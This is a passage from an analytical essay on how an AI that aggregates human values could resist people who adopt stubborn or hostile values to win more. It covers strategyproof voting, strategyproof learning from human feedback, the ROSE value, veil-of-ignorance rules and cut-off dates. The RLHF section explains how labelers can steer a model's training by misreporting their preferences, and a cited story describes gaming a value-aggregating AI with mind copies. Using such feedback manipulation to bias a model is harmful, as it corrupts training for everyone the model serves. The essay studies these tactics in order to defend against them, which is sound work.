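Some rules remove the incentive to report false preferences. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) worked out what these rules have in common, at least when they use only people's rankings of the alternatives. He assumed that each participant ranks a finite set of alternatives without ties, that any ranking is possible, and that the rule turns the rankings into a lottery over the alternatives. A rule is strategyproof if no false ranking can raise a participant's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with the true ranking.

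He proved that every such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either only one participant can affect the outcome or only two fixed alternatives can win. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, give the most relevant consequence here. If there are at least three alternatives, and the rule never chooses one when there is another that everybody prefers, then the rule must be a random dictatorship. A random dictatorship actually holds the kind of lottery that the delegates in Parliamentary CEV only expect, and each participant has a fixed chance of being selected.

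Relaxing the second condition slightly doesn't help much. Brandt and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule that seldom chooses such inferior alternatives must still be mostly a random dictatorship. With ten alternatives, a rule that never gives an inferior one more than a 1% chance must behave as a random dictatorship at least 90% of the time. Allowing ties in the rankings doesn't help much either. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), the only reasonable strategyproof rules are then slightly weaker random dictatorships.

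Designers have more room to create a strategyproof rule if the rule can use the strength of people's preferences, or if they know in advance what sort of preferences people will have. It is unclear how much more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes finding every strategyproof rule for people who maximize expected utility as a long-standing open problem.

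One strategyproof rule for the 100-unit game is to give each party 50 units without asking what they want. This is hard to fault if everyone only wants more units. But it rules out changes that would help someone and hurt no one, such as tossing a coin for all 100 hectares when one party is the community with the burial ground.

A random dictatorship would use that coin toss. B asks for all 100 units whether it holds its original values or the hard value, so it expects 50 either way and has no reason to switch. The rule also works well for sincere holders of the hard value, because they never have to accept half of something they regard as indivisible.

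A random dictatorship cannot produce a compromise. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, voters disagree strongly about the best alternative but share a second choice, which a random dictatorship will never pick. For Tomasik's two factions, a random dictatorship weighted by their odds of winning would be no better than their race for control. If A needs 20 units to survive, a guaranteed 50 is far better for A than an even chance of 100 or nothing.

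It also sometimes puts a spoiler in charge. In Yudkowsky's example, the 1% of people who are spoilers would have a 1% chance of actually creating hell, whereas in Parliamentary CEV they would only receive concessions in exchange for giving up that chance.

In the case where B's slight wish to hurt A won B 75 units, using the lottery as the final rule would give B only 50 on average, so B would gain nothing from ill will. But A would then face the lottery, which is worth 0 to A, instead of getting 25 units from the bargain. The bargain is better for A once B has become hostile, but the lottery is better if the lack of a reward would have kept B from becoming hostile. The choice probably depends on how many people would be hateful even without a reward. Among eight billion there will be some, and with a superintelligent AI, one bad draw could be disastrous. Random dictatorship therefore seems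 much too dangerous for making a single decision about everything.

Picking a new dictator at random for each small decision limits the danger. If the AI tosses a coin for every unit, A and B will each get close to 50. That suits people who care about each unit separately, but the community would have almost no chance of winning all 80 hectares of its burial ground.

### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

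Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to existing systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people called labelers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that labelers prefer. Labelers can try to steer the model by misreporting which answers they prefer.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers. Policy A gives each of them half a point, while policy B gives the first three quarters and the second nothing. If both are honest, the method picks A, which has the higher total. But if the first labeler claims to dislike whatever the second likes, A seems worth nothing to him. B then wins by three quarters to a half, and he gains a quarter of a point. He is faking the ill will that Parliamentary CEV rewards, and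 a labeler who really felt it would get the same result.

They also show that one dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method designed to maximize total welfare. But with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies a result like Gibbard's. By that result, a strategyproof method must either follow a single labeler, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may be nearly worthless to everyone.

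To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues add the assumption that each labeler's preferences are a set of weights on features of the model's behavior. Their method estimates these weights and takes the median weight on each feature. A labeler whose weight is already above the median can't move the median by claiming a higher one. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with the data.

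If each labeler makes n comparisons, nobody can gain more by lying than an amount that shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss of welfare is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second, so the number of comparisons per person has to grow faster than the square of the number of people.

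A median may discourage stubbornness because an extreme demand counts no more than a moderate one on the same side, but this is guaranteed only if the AI can adjust every feature independently. That condition fails in the 100-unit game, where each unit that A gets is one that B does not. The guarantee is likely to fail wherever people compete for the same thing.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that random dictatorship is then strategyproof, and so is voting on each question separately, provided that more votes for an answer never make it less likely. A single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developers like, so they don't have to draw a dictator or keep a separate model for each person.

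Random dictatorship can lose nearly all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real judgments, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the rule lost only a limited part of the possible welfare in each. These results are encouraging, but the people in those studies had little reason to cultivate extreme views. The spoilers and fanatics who matter for value bargaining are also rare, so a sample of a few thousand people could easily contain none.

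Whether ordinary training is strategyproof depends on how the model turns feedback into answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if labelers always choose the answer they prefer, and the model gives each answer about as often as labelers favor it, the result is close to a strategyproof vote. But Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that training which only maximizes the estimated reward will always give the more popular of two answers, however small its lead. A small group can then gain a lot by changing which answer leads.

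Kim and colleagues settle for limiting what a group can gain from false rankings. No group can use them to raise its favorite option's probability above a limit that depends on the group's share of the population. In the strictest version, a group with 10% of the population can give its favorite at most a 10% chance. Random dictatorship meets even this version, but a developer can't work out its result from comparisons of pairs. For example, if half of a population ranks pie above curry above clams and the other half ranks them in reverse, every comparison comes out even. The same happens if half rank curry above pie above clams and the rest do the reverse. But random dictatorship would choose between pie and clams in the first population and between curry and clams in the second. Kim and colleagues propose a method that estimates which populations fit the data and satisfies a looser version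 of the limit.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) deals with people who give feedback continually, as drivers do to a navigation app. Their preferences can change over time, which makes it hard to tell a false report from a new preference.

### The ROSE value and threats of destruction

Someone can also gain in a bargain by threatening to destroy things, and some bargaining rules encourage this. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses one such rule, the CoCo value, which is for people who can pay each other. Each side picks a fallback plan in case they fail to agree, and they split the gains from agreeing equally, so a side can gain by choosing a plan that hurts the other. If B loses nothing by pressing a button that A would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value lets B demand $500 for leaving it alone.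 People would then have an incentive to invent more harmful threats.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction, to take that incentive away. For two players, it works as follows:

1. A coin toss decides who moves first. Suppose it is A.
2. A chooses an action and expects B to respond in whatever way is best for B. A then pays B just enough to choose the response with the highest total for both instead, and keeps the rest. Let E_A be the most that A can make this way.
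3. B offers A that same amount in return for cooperating on the best plan overall, whose total value is T. B keeps what is left, which is T − E_A.
4. The value of the game is the average over both orders, so A gets (T + E_A − E_B)/2 and B gets (T + E_B − E_A)/2.

The button is now useless as a threat. If B moves first and presses it, the total and the amount that A could get alone both fall by $1,000. B's profit is the difference between the two, so it stays the same.

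This assumes that B doesn't care about the button. If B would enjoy pressing it as much as having $400, the formula gives B $400 for not pressing it. B's payment depends on how much B wants to do harm, not on how much A fears it. This improves on Parliamentary CEV, where the slightest wish to hurt A won B 25 extra units. But it still rewards B for adopting the preference strategically, because B receives $400 for giving up nothing it originally valued. A stronger taste for cruelty would have earned B more, up to almost $1,000. If B valued pressing the button at more than $1,000, the plan with the highest total would be to press it.

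A reader of Diffractor's earlier post raised a similar worry about a different proposal, in which each side's fallback had to be its own best response to the other's. This requirement gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. The reader did not consider this a strong objection, since the scheme did not reward honesty anyway.

The ROSE value also fails to protect A from B's floor. When there is no money and the possible deals lie on a straight line, as they do here, the rule picks the midpoint between the best deal for A that B would accept and the best deal for B that A would accept. With the harsher floor of 80, A can get at most 20 units and B at most 100, so B gets 90, the same as under the Nash solution. If neither party could refuse, each could get at most 100, and they would get 50 each. B still gains from the floor because B's right to walk away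 limits what A can ask for.

Diffractor proved that, for any number of players, the ROSE value's payoffs add up to the largest possible total, change only slightly when preferences change slightly, and give each player at least as much as it could guarantee on its own. Adding a button that destroys a fixed amount of utility does not change the payoffs, however much it destroys. Diffractor also proved that in the simplest case, where one player can only pay and the other can act, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five reasonable conditions. Diffractor could extend that proof to two active players only with conditions that seemed less natural.

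The remaining threats are conditional. A player might arrange for the responses the other side prefers to turn out badly, while leaving alone the responses that favor the threatener. Such threats still work under the ROSE value, but only in proportion to what the threatener gains, so a threat that gains B $10 and could cost A $100 sets A back by about $10. Diffractor leaves open whether a better rule could deal with these threats or whether none exists. Other open questions are how to handle private information, whether the version without money always has a solution, how to compute the value quickly, and whether it follows from simpler assumptions about agents. The version without money can also have several solutions, so the players would have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor later reported a new candidate rule that deals with conditional threats, but it still needed a lot of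 work.

A reader objected that the rule would make an honest baker lose money. Bob has spent a dollar on ingredients and baked bread that he can only give to Alice or throw away, so under the rule she needs to pay him only a cent. To resist threats, the rule leaves out how much Alice would lose without the bread, and for the same reason it leaves out what Bob has already spent for her benefit. The reader's solution was for Bob to phone Alice before baking. If she knows she will want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $1.01 whether or not she wants it, or $2.02 only if she does.

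## Fixing weights and reference points behind a veil of ignorance

Designers could also settle the terms of a value bargain in advance, like the price of Bob's bread. They would ask which bargaining weights and reference point the principals would have chosen before they knew what they would value, and build those into the AI. Philosophers describe people in this position, real or imagined, as being behind a veil of ignorance. If the terms don't depend on what anyone turns out to want, nobody can get better terms by becoming stubborn later.

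Suppose that A and B, not knowing what either will value, would choose equal weights and a reference point at which each gets 50 units and neither is hurt. The Nash solution never leaves a party worse off than at the reference point, so a flexible A can always expect at least 50 units. B can therefore expect at most 50, whether B adopts a minimum demand of 80, a wish to hurt A or a love of lakes.

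Gains above the reference point are still up for grabs. If A and B could produce another 40 units by cooperating, they would normally get 70 each. But B could come to regard any deal that gives B less than 85 units as worse than no deal. The Nash solution would then maximize

(90 − b) × (b − 85)

and give B 87.5 units, leaving A with only 2.5 of the extra 40. By Armstrong's proof, a liar could do the same. To prevent this, the parties behind the veil would have to fix the shares themselves, for example by agreeing that each gets half of whatever there is.

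### What Harsanyi and Rawls hide

The economist John Harsanyi used a veil of this kind in the 1950s to explain what makes a preference a moral one. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a man who prefers capitalism because it makes him rich, while socialism would make him a minor official at best. That is only a personal preference. To judge morally, he should choose as if he had an equal chance, 1/n in a society of n people, of ending up in each person's place. His expected utility is then the average of everyone's utility, so he picks the system with the higher average.

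Imagining yourself in someone's place includes taking on their tastes. Harsanyi says that whether a diet full of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory depends on whether they like fish, not on whether the person judging does. So the person choosing behind the veil knows what everyone values, but not which of them he will be.

This deals well with spoilers. In Yudkowsky's example, where hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, Harsanyi's chooser has a 99% chance of being one of the victims. For hell to have the higher average utility, each spoiler would have to enjoy it about 10,000 times as much as anyone else enjoys heaven.

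The veil of ignorance handles B's floor badly if the AI applies it after B's values have changed. With the harsher floor of 80, each unit adds 1/20 to B's utility and only 1/100 to A's. If both utilities are on the same scale, the average is highest when B gets all 100 units, which is even more than the Nash solution gives B. The designers would need to use the veil earlier, to choose a rule while people can still respond to it by changing their values. Harsanyi's principle allows this because it covers institutions and practices as well as single decisions.

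The philosopher John Rawls, who made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), hides much more from the parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Otherwise, the powerful could use what Rawls calls their "threat advantage" to get better terms. The parties therefore choose principles for sharing "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, which people need whatever their goals. They all have the same information and interests, so they have nothing to bargain over.

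Rawls thinks people behind the veil would follow the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. If the units are primary goods, that means 50 each, and B's floor makes no difference. This result depends on Rawls counting goods rather than satisfaction. An AI that tried to make the less satisfied party as satisfied as possible would give B 83 units under the harsher floor, because that split gives both parties the same utility, one sixth.

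Harsanyi thought maximin absurd. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. He also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If you are offered either $100 if a candidate wins or $100 if she loses, your choice shows that you think one result is at least as likely as the other. On this view, anyone who follows maximin is treating the worst outcome as practically certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls answered that the choice behind the veil of ignorance is unlike others because it is permanent and settles everyone's prospects, and that maximin makes sense when the safest option is acceptable and the others could turn out to be intolerable.

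Philosophers still disagree about how people should choose behind a veil of ignorance. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, says that Rawls and Harsanyi start from different moral ideals and that neither has simply made a mistake in decision theory. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that the equal probabilities in a more recent proposal by the philosopher Lara Buchak require information that Rawls's parties should not have. For value bargaining, the relevant information is how many people sincerely hold uncompromising values.

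### Choosing a rule for the 100 units

Someone behind the veil knows about the 100-unit game but not whether they will be flexible or a sincere holder with a floor of 80. They can choose a rule that bases the shares on the parties' values, or one that always gives each party 50 units.

If values set the shares, two flexible parties can each expect only 18 units, because each adopts the floor 80% of the time. With fixed shares, each gets 50. When a sincere holder faces a flexible party and values set the shares, the holder gets 90 units, worth 0.5, and the flexible party gets 10, worth 0.1. With fixed shares, each gets 50 units, which are worth nothing to the sincere holder and 0.5 to the flexible party.

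| Total utility of the pair | Values set the shares | Fixed equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Two flexible parties** | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| **One sincere holder, one flexible party** | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Fixed shares gain 0.64 in a flexible pair and lose 0.10 in a mixed pair. If m is the proportion of mixed pairs, fixed shares are better on average when

0.64 × (1 − m) > 0.10 × m

which holds until m reaches about 86%. This leaves out pairs of two sincere holders, who get nothing they value under either rule. If people meet at random, fixed shares win unless more than about 76% of them are sincere holders.

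Much of this result depends on how often two flexible people both adopt the floor. When only one of them does, they still share all 100 units, as 90 and 10. The whole gain of 0.64 comes from the 64% of cases in which both adopt it and get nothing. Few people can change their values at will, so the true percentage may be far lower. If two flexible people wasted the units only 1% of the time, fixed shares would be worse as soon as 9% of pairs were mixed.

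The calculation also assumes that a full 100 units is equally good for everyone. If keeping the burial ground matters twice as much to its community as 100 units matter to a flexible party, the limit falls from 86% to 52%, and if it matters ten times as much, to 12%. With the harsher floor, 50 units are worth −1.5 to a sincere holder, and the limit is 29%.

Harsanyi thought that people could make such comparisons reasonably well because the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so anyone with your biology and history would have your preferences. The game theorist Ken Binmore is more skeptical in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007). He thinks people learn their standards of comparison by imitating those they admire, so the standards reflect who has power in their society. If a community's neighbors think its graves are unimportant, the designers could easily think so too.

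The assumption that the flexible party recognizes a sincere holder and gives way also favors letting values set the shares. If that party could not recognize sincere holders and adopted the floor 80% of the time anyway, the average total for a mixed pair would drop from 0.60 to 0.12, and fixed shares would do better regardless of the number of sincere holders.

Someone behind the veil would probably not want rigid shares if the AI could use lotteries. Suppose 50 units each is only the reference point, and B has the milder floor, so that any share up to 80 is worth nothing to B. The Nash solution then gives B a one-in-four chance of all 100 units and A a three-in-four chance. The total is 1, which is better than letting values set a definite division in either kind of pair, so the 86% limit disappears. A strategic adopter would expect 25 units instead of 50 and regret the change. The community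 would have a one-in-four chance of keeping its burial ground whole, half the chance a coin toss would give it.

Lotteries don't help people with the harsher floor or people who would never gamble with graves. Rawls's parties would know they might turn out to be such people, and he has them protect freedom of conscience before they divide income and wealth. They might therefore exempt burial grounds from the equal division. The exemption seems the most humane solution, but it gives people a reason to acquire burial grounds.

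### Gauthier's bargain without a veil

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier restricts the starting point of a bargain to make it fair among people who know who they are and what they want. Nobody may make others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, unless this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off by the same standard. So people cannot rob or threaten each other first and then bargain from the resulting position.

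Gauthier's condition rules out the lottery in Parliamentary CEV as a reference point, at least where it rewards cruelty. If B had never had anything to do with A, B could not have hurt A, so B loses nothing by being forbidden to. The condition is harder to apply to B's lake, because B could flood the valley if A did not exist, and A could live there undisturbed if B did not exist. Each therefore seems to have a complaint against the other.

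It does nothing about a floor, because refusing a deal leaves the other party no worse off than if they had never met. Gauthier's bargainers each begin by claiming the most they could get. They then settle on the deal that makes the largest concession as small as possible, with each concession measured as a fraction of what that party stood to gain. For two parties this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and with the harsher floor it again gives B 90 units.

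In *Social Contract II* (1988), Binmore objects that Gauthier's starting point is ad hoc. He thinks the situation, not the theorist, should determine where bargaining begins. But an AI's designers have to choose a starting point, as the many candidates for the reference point of Parliamentary CEV show.

### Once the veil lifts

Binmore's more serious objection, which applies to Harsanyi and Rawls as well as to Gauthier, is that people have not made a promise just because they would have made it in an imaginary situation. Once they find out who they are, those who did badly have a reason to ignore the terms, even if they would once have agreed to them. Binmore complains that Harsanyi invents "moral commitment" and Rawls invents "natural duty" to hold people to the agreement. He argues that without a real enforcer, people can only agree on arrangements that they will keep to out of self-interest.

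The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had also objected that hypothetical agreements don't bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls replied that his thought experiment creates no new obligations and only helps people see what their existing convictions about justice imply. That may be a good reason for the designers to choose fair terms, but it won't necessarily persuade the community with the burial ground, whose own convictions are about the graves.

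Binmore analyzes the case without enforcement. The economist Robert Sugden, in a reply printed with Binmore's lecture, explains that Binmore lets anyone who dislikes the result demand that everyone go back behind the veil. In the 100-unit game, that would undo fixed shares. Suppose everyone now knows that the pair consists of a sincere holder and a flexible party, and each imagines an even chance of being either. Letting values set the shares is worth 0.3 on average, while fixed shares are worth 0.25, so both would vote to drop the fixed shares. A strategic adopter whose values had really changed could demand the same new vote, so it would again gain from having adopted stubborn values.

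Fixed terms therefore work only if nobody can reopen them. A powerful AI might be the enforcer that Binmore says is missing. He grants that Harsanyi's argument would work for an all-powerful, benign government that existed to enforce what people decided under fair conditions. But he says the argument fails if the officials have interests of their own, and the people who build and control the AI certainly will.

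### Deals made in real ignorance

People sometimes make such agreements because they don't know what will happen to them. Binmore's example is vampire bats, which can starve if they go about sixty hours without food. Bats that have found blood share it with hungry companions, who are likely to return the favor. The bats are in effect insuring one another, since any of them could fail to find blood tomorrow. Binmore thinks human fairness grew out of similar arrangements. Unlike people buying insurance, who are uncertain about their future, people who imagine themselves behind Rawls's veil only pretend not to know who they are.

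The research organization Forethought applies this to AI in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The paper's main example is a race between the United States and China, in which each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it take nearly everything. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning is worth 4 and losing 0, so the race is worth 2 on average. That is the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give each country 5,000.

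Since each needs only 100 units to be as well off as in the race, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are surplus. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

It shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, from about 60% of the total at odds of 90 to 10 to 37% at 95 to 5 and 9% at 99 to 1. Both countries prefer an even split to the race as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning.

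Waiting reduces the surplus on average, even if the odds might become more equal. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance and news will soon move this to either 81% or 99%, with equal probability. The surplus is about 6,000 units now. It would rise to about 8,300 in the first case but fall to about 900 in the second, an average of 4,600. Forethought concludes that both sides should want to agree early, though the weaker one may have to offer the stronger one a larger share to persuade it not to wait.

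These gains come entirely from the countries' dislike of risk. If they valued every unit equally, the race would be worth 5,000.5 units to each and they would have no reason to accept 5,000. A country that cared only about getting more than 80% of everything would also have no reason to accept, since half of the total would be worthless to it and the race would give it an even chance of winning.

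This is a weak defense against stubbornness because the countries also know what they value. At even odds, any split that gives each country more than 1% is better for both than the race. A country that had come to insist on 98% could still expect the other to accept the remaining 2%, or 200 units. Uncertainty about who will win makes agreement more attractive, but it doesn't stop the parties from fighting over the surplus as A and B do.

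Uncertainty about future values would help more. People who expect an AI to work out what they would want after much more thought don't yet know what that is, and parents don't know what their grandchildren will believe. They therefore have reason to accept terms that would be fair to them whatever those values turn out to be. A strategic adopter doesn't share this uncertainty, because they have already decided which values to adopt.

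Forethought also considers trades about unsettled moral questions. In one example, Ava gives a moral theory a 10% chance of being true, and thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben cares equally about both possibilities, and each of them will have 50 units of resources either way. Ava promises Ben 6 units if the theory is false, in return for all of his if it is true. This nearly doubles the good she expects to do and slightly raises the number of units Ben can expect. Sincere holders with fixed shares might use trades like this to protect what matters most to them by giving up something elsewhere, and strategic adopters would have to give something up too.

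Countries have no higher authority to enforce their deals, so Forethought considers other ways to enforce them. The two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small violations while neither can win outright, or they could renegotiate every few decades. They could hand retaliation to AI systems that would carry it out even when it no longer helped, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the deal. Each side would have to verify that the other's systems worked as promised, and it might be easy to develop a decisive technology in secret. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. A reader of its summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken such agreements once they no longer needed them.

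Early agreements can also be unwise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. People could do the same on a far larger scale if they sign away their part of the future before they understand its value. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, letting judges cancel deals that were clearly foolish when people made them, and limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim.

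These protections partly conflict with the purpose of fixing terms early. If a judge can cancel a bad agreement, people who regret a fair one will ask to have it canceled too. Forethought wants judges to distinguish mistakes from bad luck, but judges would also have to recognize people who had changed their values since signing.

### Who gets a place behind the veil

Harsanyi assumes an equal chance of being each person, so his probabilities depend on who counts as a person and how many there are. Rawls's parties don't know this about their society, and guessing can give almost any answer. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the numbers lists eight kinds of pair and considers them equally likely. In one kind, both parties are flexible. In each of the other seven, a flexible party faces someone with a sacred value, and that value is different for each kind. Mixed pairs then make up 87.5%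 of the total, just above the 86% limit, so letting values set the shares seems better. If the list had only six sacred values, fixed shares would seem better. Rawls's reluctance to use probabilities makes more sense here than in Harsanyi's example of the plane to Chicago.

Counting actual people avoids this problem but gives groups a reason to grow. Suppose groups A and B have ten people each, and everyone gets an equal share of the 100 units, so each group gets 50. If B grows to 41 members while A stays at ten, B gets just over 80 units and satisfies its floor without demanding anything. Each member's share falls from 5 units to about 2, so growth doesn't help people who want things for themselves, but it does help those who care about what the group can do together, such as keeping a burial ground or building temples.

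Raising children in a faith takes decades, and people have children for many other reasons. If the AI also counted digital minds as people, a group could grow much faster by copying them.

The designers could instead give each group a fixed weight, regardless of its size. But B's group could then split into two sects with nearly the same beliefs. Each of the three groups would get a third, so B's people would get 67 units in total. Giving equal weight to everyone alive on a particular day would stop both tricks, but anyone born later would get none.

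## Disregarding commitments made after the scheme is announced

Designers who count only the people alive on a particular day can also disregard values adopted after that day. If B adopts a floor of 80 units after the cut-off date, the AI still divides the 100 units according to B's old values, and each party gets 50. The community with the burial ground still gets 90 hectares, because its members wanted to keep the ground whole long before the date. Restricting what people may declare and giving fixed equal shares both put a boundary through the graves, so a cut-off date looks better than either, provided that the AI can tell who valued what and when.

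### A snapshot or a filter

This rule has two versions. In the snapshot version, the AI uses people's values as they stood on the cut-off date. In the filter version, it uses their present values, except any they adopted because of the scheme.

In Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a short story posted online, the villain Dr. Evil learns that an AI will carry out CEV in a week and give every human equal weight. He makes a trillion computer copies of his mind and gives each a slightly different experience, so that the AI will count them as separate people. Everyone else together ends up with less than 1% of the weight. One reader suggested that the AI could start from humanity as it was when the idea of CEV first appeared, or could try to infer whether anyone had gamed the system. Either would also stop someone from killing off the people who disagreed with him.

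The designers can't rely on the AI to think of such a rule itself. Another reader expected the AI to commit to disregarding the copies, since this would make everyone better off. Wei Dai asked by whose values everyone would be better off. He argued that if Dr. Evil's copies have 99% of the weight, an AI that serves everyone equally has no reason to disregard them, and the reader agreed.

CEV already includes a kind of filter. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ask, for each desire, whether the person wants it to count. That would remove urges that people are ashamed of, but probably not B's floor. Before the change, B wanted the floor to count because it would win B 40 extra units. B still wants it to count afterwards, because B now considers anything up to 80 units worthless.

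### Yudkowsky's three-stage check

Yudkowsky described a more specific filter while dealing with another problem. Suppose that 90% of people are selfish at heart, and that even with more knowledge and thought they would want a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The people who built and funded the AI would then regret having handed over control. Arbital describes a check that they could use without choosing the outcome themselves:

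1. The AI works out CEV for everyone on Earth as though nobody were going to check the result. If any of the people it extrapolates worries about the check, the AI deletes that concern and carries on as though they had never had it. It then works out a separate CEV for the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, which can accept or reject the result but not amend it.
2. If the contributors' CEV rejects the result, the AI works out everyone's CEV again. This time it leaves out any part of people's thinking that would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if it had the power to. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback too.
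3. If the fallback also fails, the AI shuts down safely and the builders think again.

The AI also removes strategic thinking from the votes. The contributors' CEV cannot reject a result to try to get something better from the fallback. It has to judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, whatever the alternatives.

The stated reason is that the check would otherwise have a "UDT influence" on the result. Under UDT (updateless decision theory), an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its present situation. People who foresaw a veto could shape their wishes around it. Would-be slave owners could ask for exactly as much cruelty as the contributors would tolerate, and the check would then affect the future without anyone casting a vote. Contributors who expected 90 units from the fallback, on the other hand, would be tempted to turn down an acceptable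 50, much as B does.

Deleting a concern works for the extrapolated people because they haven't acted on it yet. B already has, so B would still regard 80 units as worthless after the AI deleted B's interest in the scheme. Deletion might be enough if B were only lying or had only made a commitment, since B would then have no reason to keep up the lie or the commitment. To undo a real change of values, the AI has to reconstruct part of B's life to work out what B would want today if B had never heard of the scheme.

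Using a snapshot of B from the cut-off date still requires Yudkowsky's deletion. Once CEV gave this earlier B more knowledge, B would learn about the bargain and see that a floor of 80 wins 40 units. Unless the AI deletes that thought, B could become a strategic adopter during the extrapolation.

### Adopting a hard value early

A snapshot does nothing about values that people adopt before the cut-off date, and some people may see the scheme coming. Let p be the probability that the scheme comes and that B then faces a flexible party. In that case an early adopter gets 90 units instead of 50. If c is the cost of living by the hard value, measured in units, adopting it early pays when

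40 × p > c

With p at 10%, B would accept a cost of up to 4 units. With p at 1%, the limit is 0.4.

This leaves out the risk that the other party has adopted a hard value as well, so that B gets nothing instead of 10. If s is the probability that the scheme comes and f is the probability that the other party is then flexible, B's average gain is

s × (40f − 10(1 − f)) = s × (50f − 10)

For a scheme that is 10% likely and an opponent who is 80% likely to be flexible, that comes to 3 units, slightly less than the 3.2 from the simpler formula.

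People who really regard most compromises as worthless will lose friends, business and many ordinary arguments. If B loses a tenth of a unit per year this way, a gain of 3 units offsets 30 years of these losses. An earlier cut-off date helps because anyone who wants to beat it has to live by the intransigent value for longer, and has to start when the scheme still looks unlikely.

Designers would lose both advantages if they announced the date in advance. If everyone knew that the AI would use the values they held next New Year's Day, B would need the floor for only that day. If B could drop it on January 2, B would get 90 units and enjoy all of them. The date therefore has to be in the past when people first hear of it. But once people expect designers to choose past dates, anyone who thinks a scheme is likely within twenty years has a reason to adopt a floor now.

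In principle, a filter that disregards values adopted for the sake of the scheme also catches people who adopted them before it was announced. But human negotiations rewarded stubbornness long before anyone proposed an AI that would, and neither this filter nor a cutoff at the announcement affects a floor that B adopted in 1990 to win a land dispute with a neighbor.

Keeping the scheme secret would also make it harder to anticipate. One of Wei Dai's readers suggested carrying out CEV first and telling the public later, but admitted that, as a member of the public, they would be suspicious of any organization that did this. In 2004, Yudkowsky expressed a milder hope that his own choices would matter, but not in a way he understood well enough to be tempted to manipulate his "extrapolated vote". Such obscurity might discourage subtle manipulation, but people could still guess that being hard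 to satisfy would benefit them. It would also make it harder for them to see whether the scheme was treating them fairly.

### Which date is early enough

Yudkowsky's essay on CEV describes his thinking as of May 2004, so nobody could have read it until around the spring of that year. One of Wei Dai's readers proposed almost the same date as a cutoff for births. The AI would at first count only people born before about 2005, who could then decide whether to add anyone else.

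A later date might not be safe, even though hardly anyone would have changed their life because of an online essay. Someone who read it in 2004 and gave p a value of one in 10,000 stood to gain only 0.004 units. That is negligible if the units are hectares, but if the 100 units are everything that humanity will ever have, it is one 25,000th of the future. A person who cared mainly about the distant future might accept a lifetime of inconvenience for that. There can't have been many such people in 2004, but there are probably more now that powerful AI looks close.

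Going back much further raises a separate question of fairness. One reader asked why it would be fair to use the population of 2000, which favors the groups that grew most during the previous century, and why those groups' gains were more legitimate than Dr. Evil's trillion copies. Another answered that Dr. Evil had acted intentionally. When someone pointed out that the Romans had wiped out the Carthaginians on purpose, the second reader replied that the Romans had not done it to gain weight in CEV, and that societies eventually forgive what their ancestors did. The first part of this reply is a good reason not to go back further, because no rule about AI can now deter the Romans, but it does not show that the distribution of people and values in 2004 was fair.

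A designer could also give each person their own cutoff date, the day they first heard of the scheme. A farmer who has never heard of CEV can't have changed his values because of it, so the AI could safely use the values he has today. However, a preacher who knew about CEV could teach an intransigent value to thousands of people who didn't.

### What the rule costs honest people

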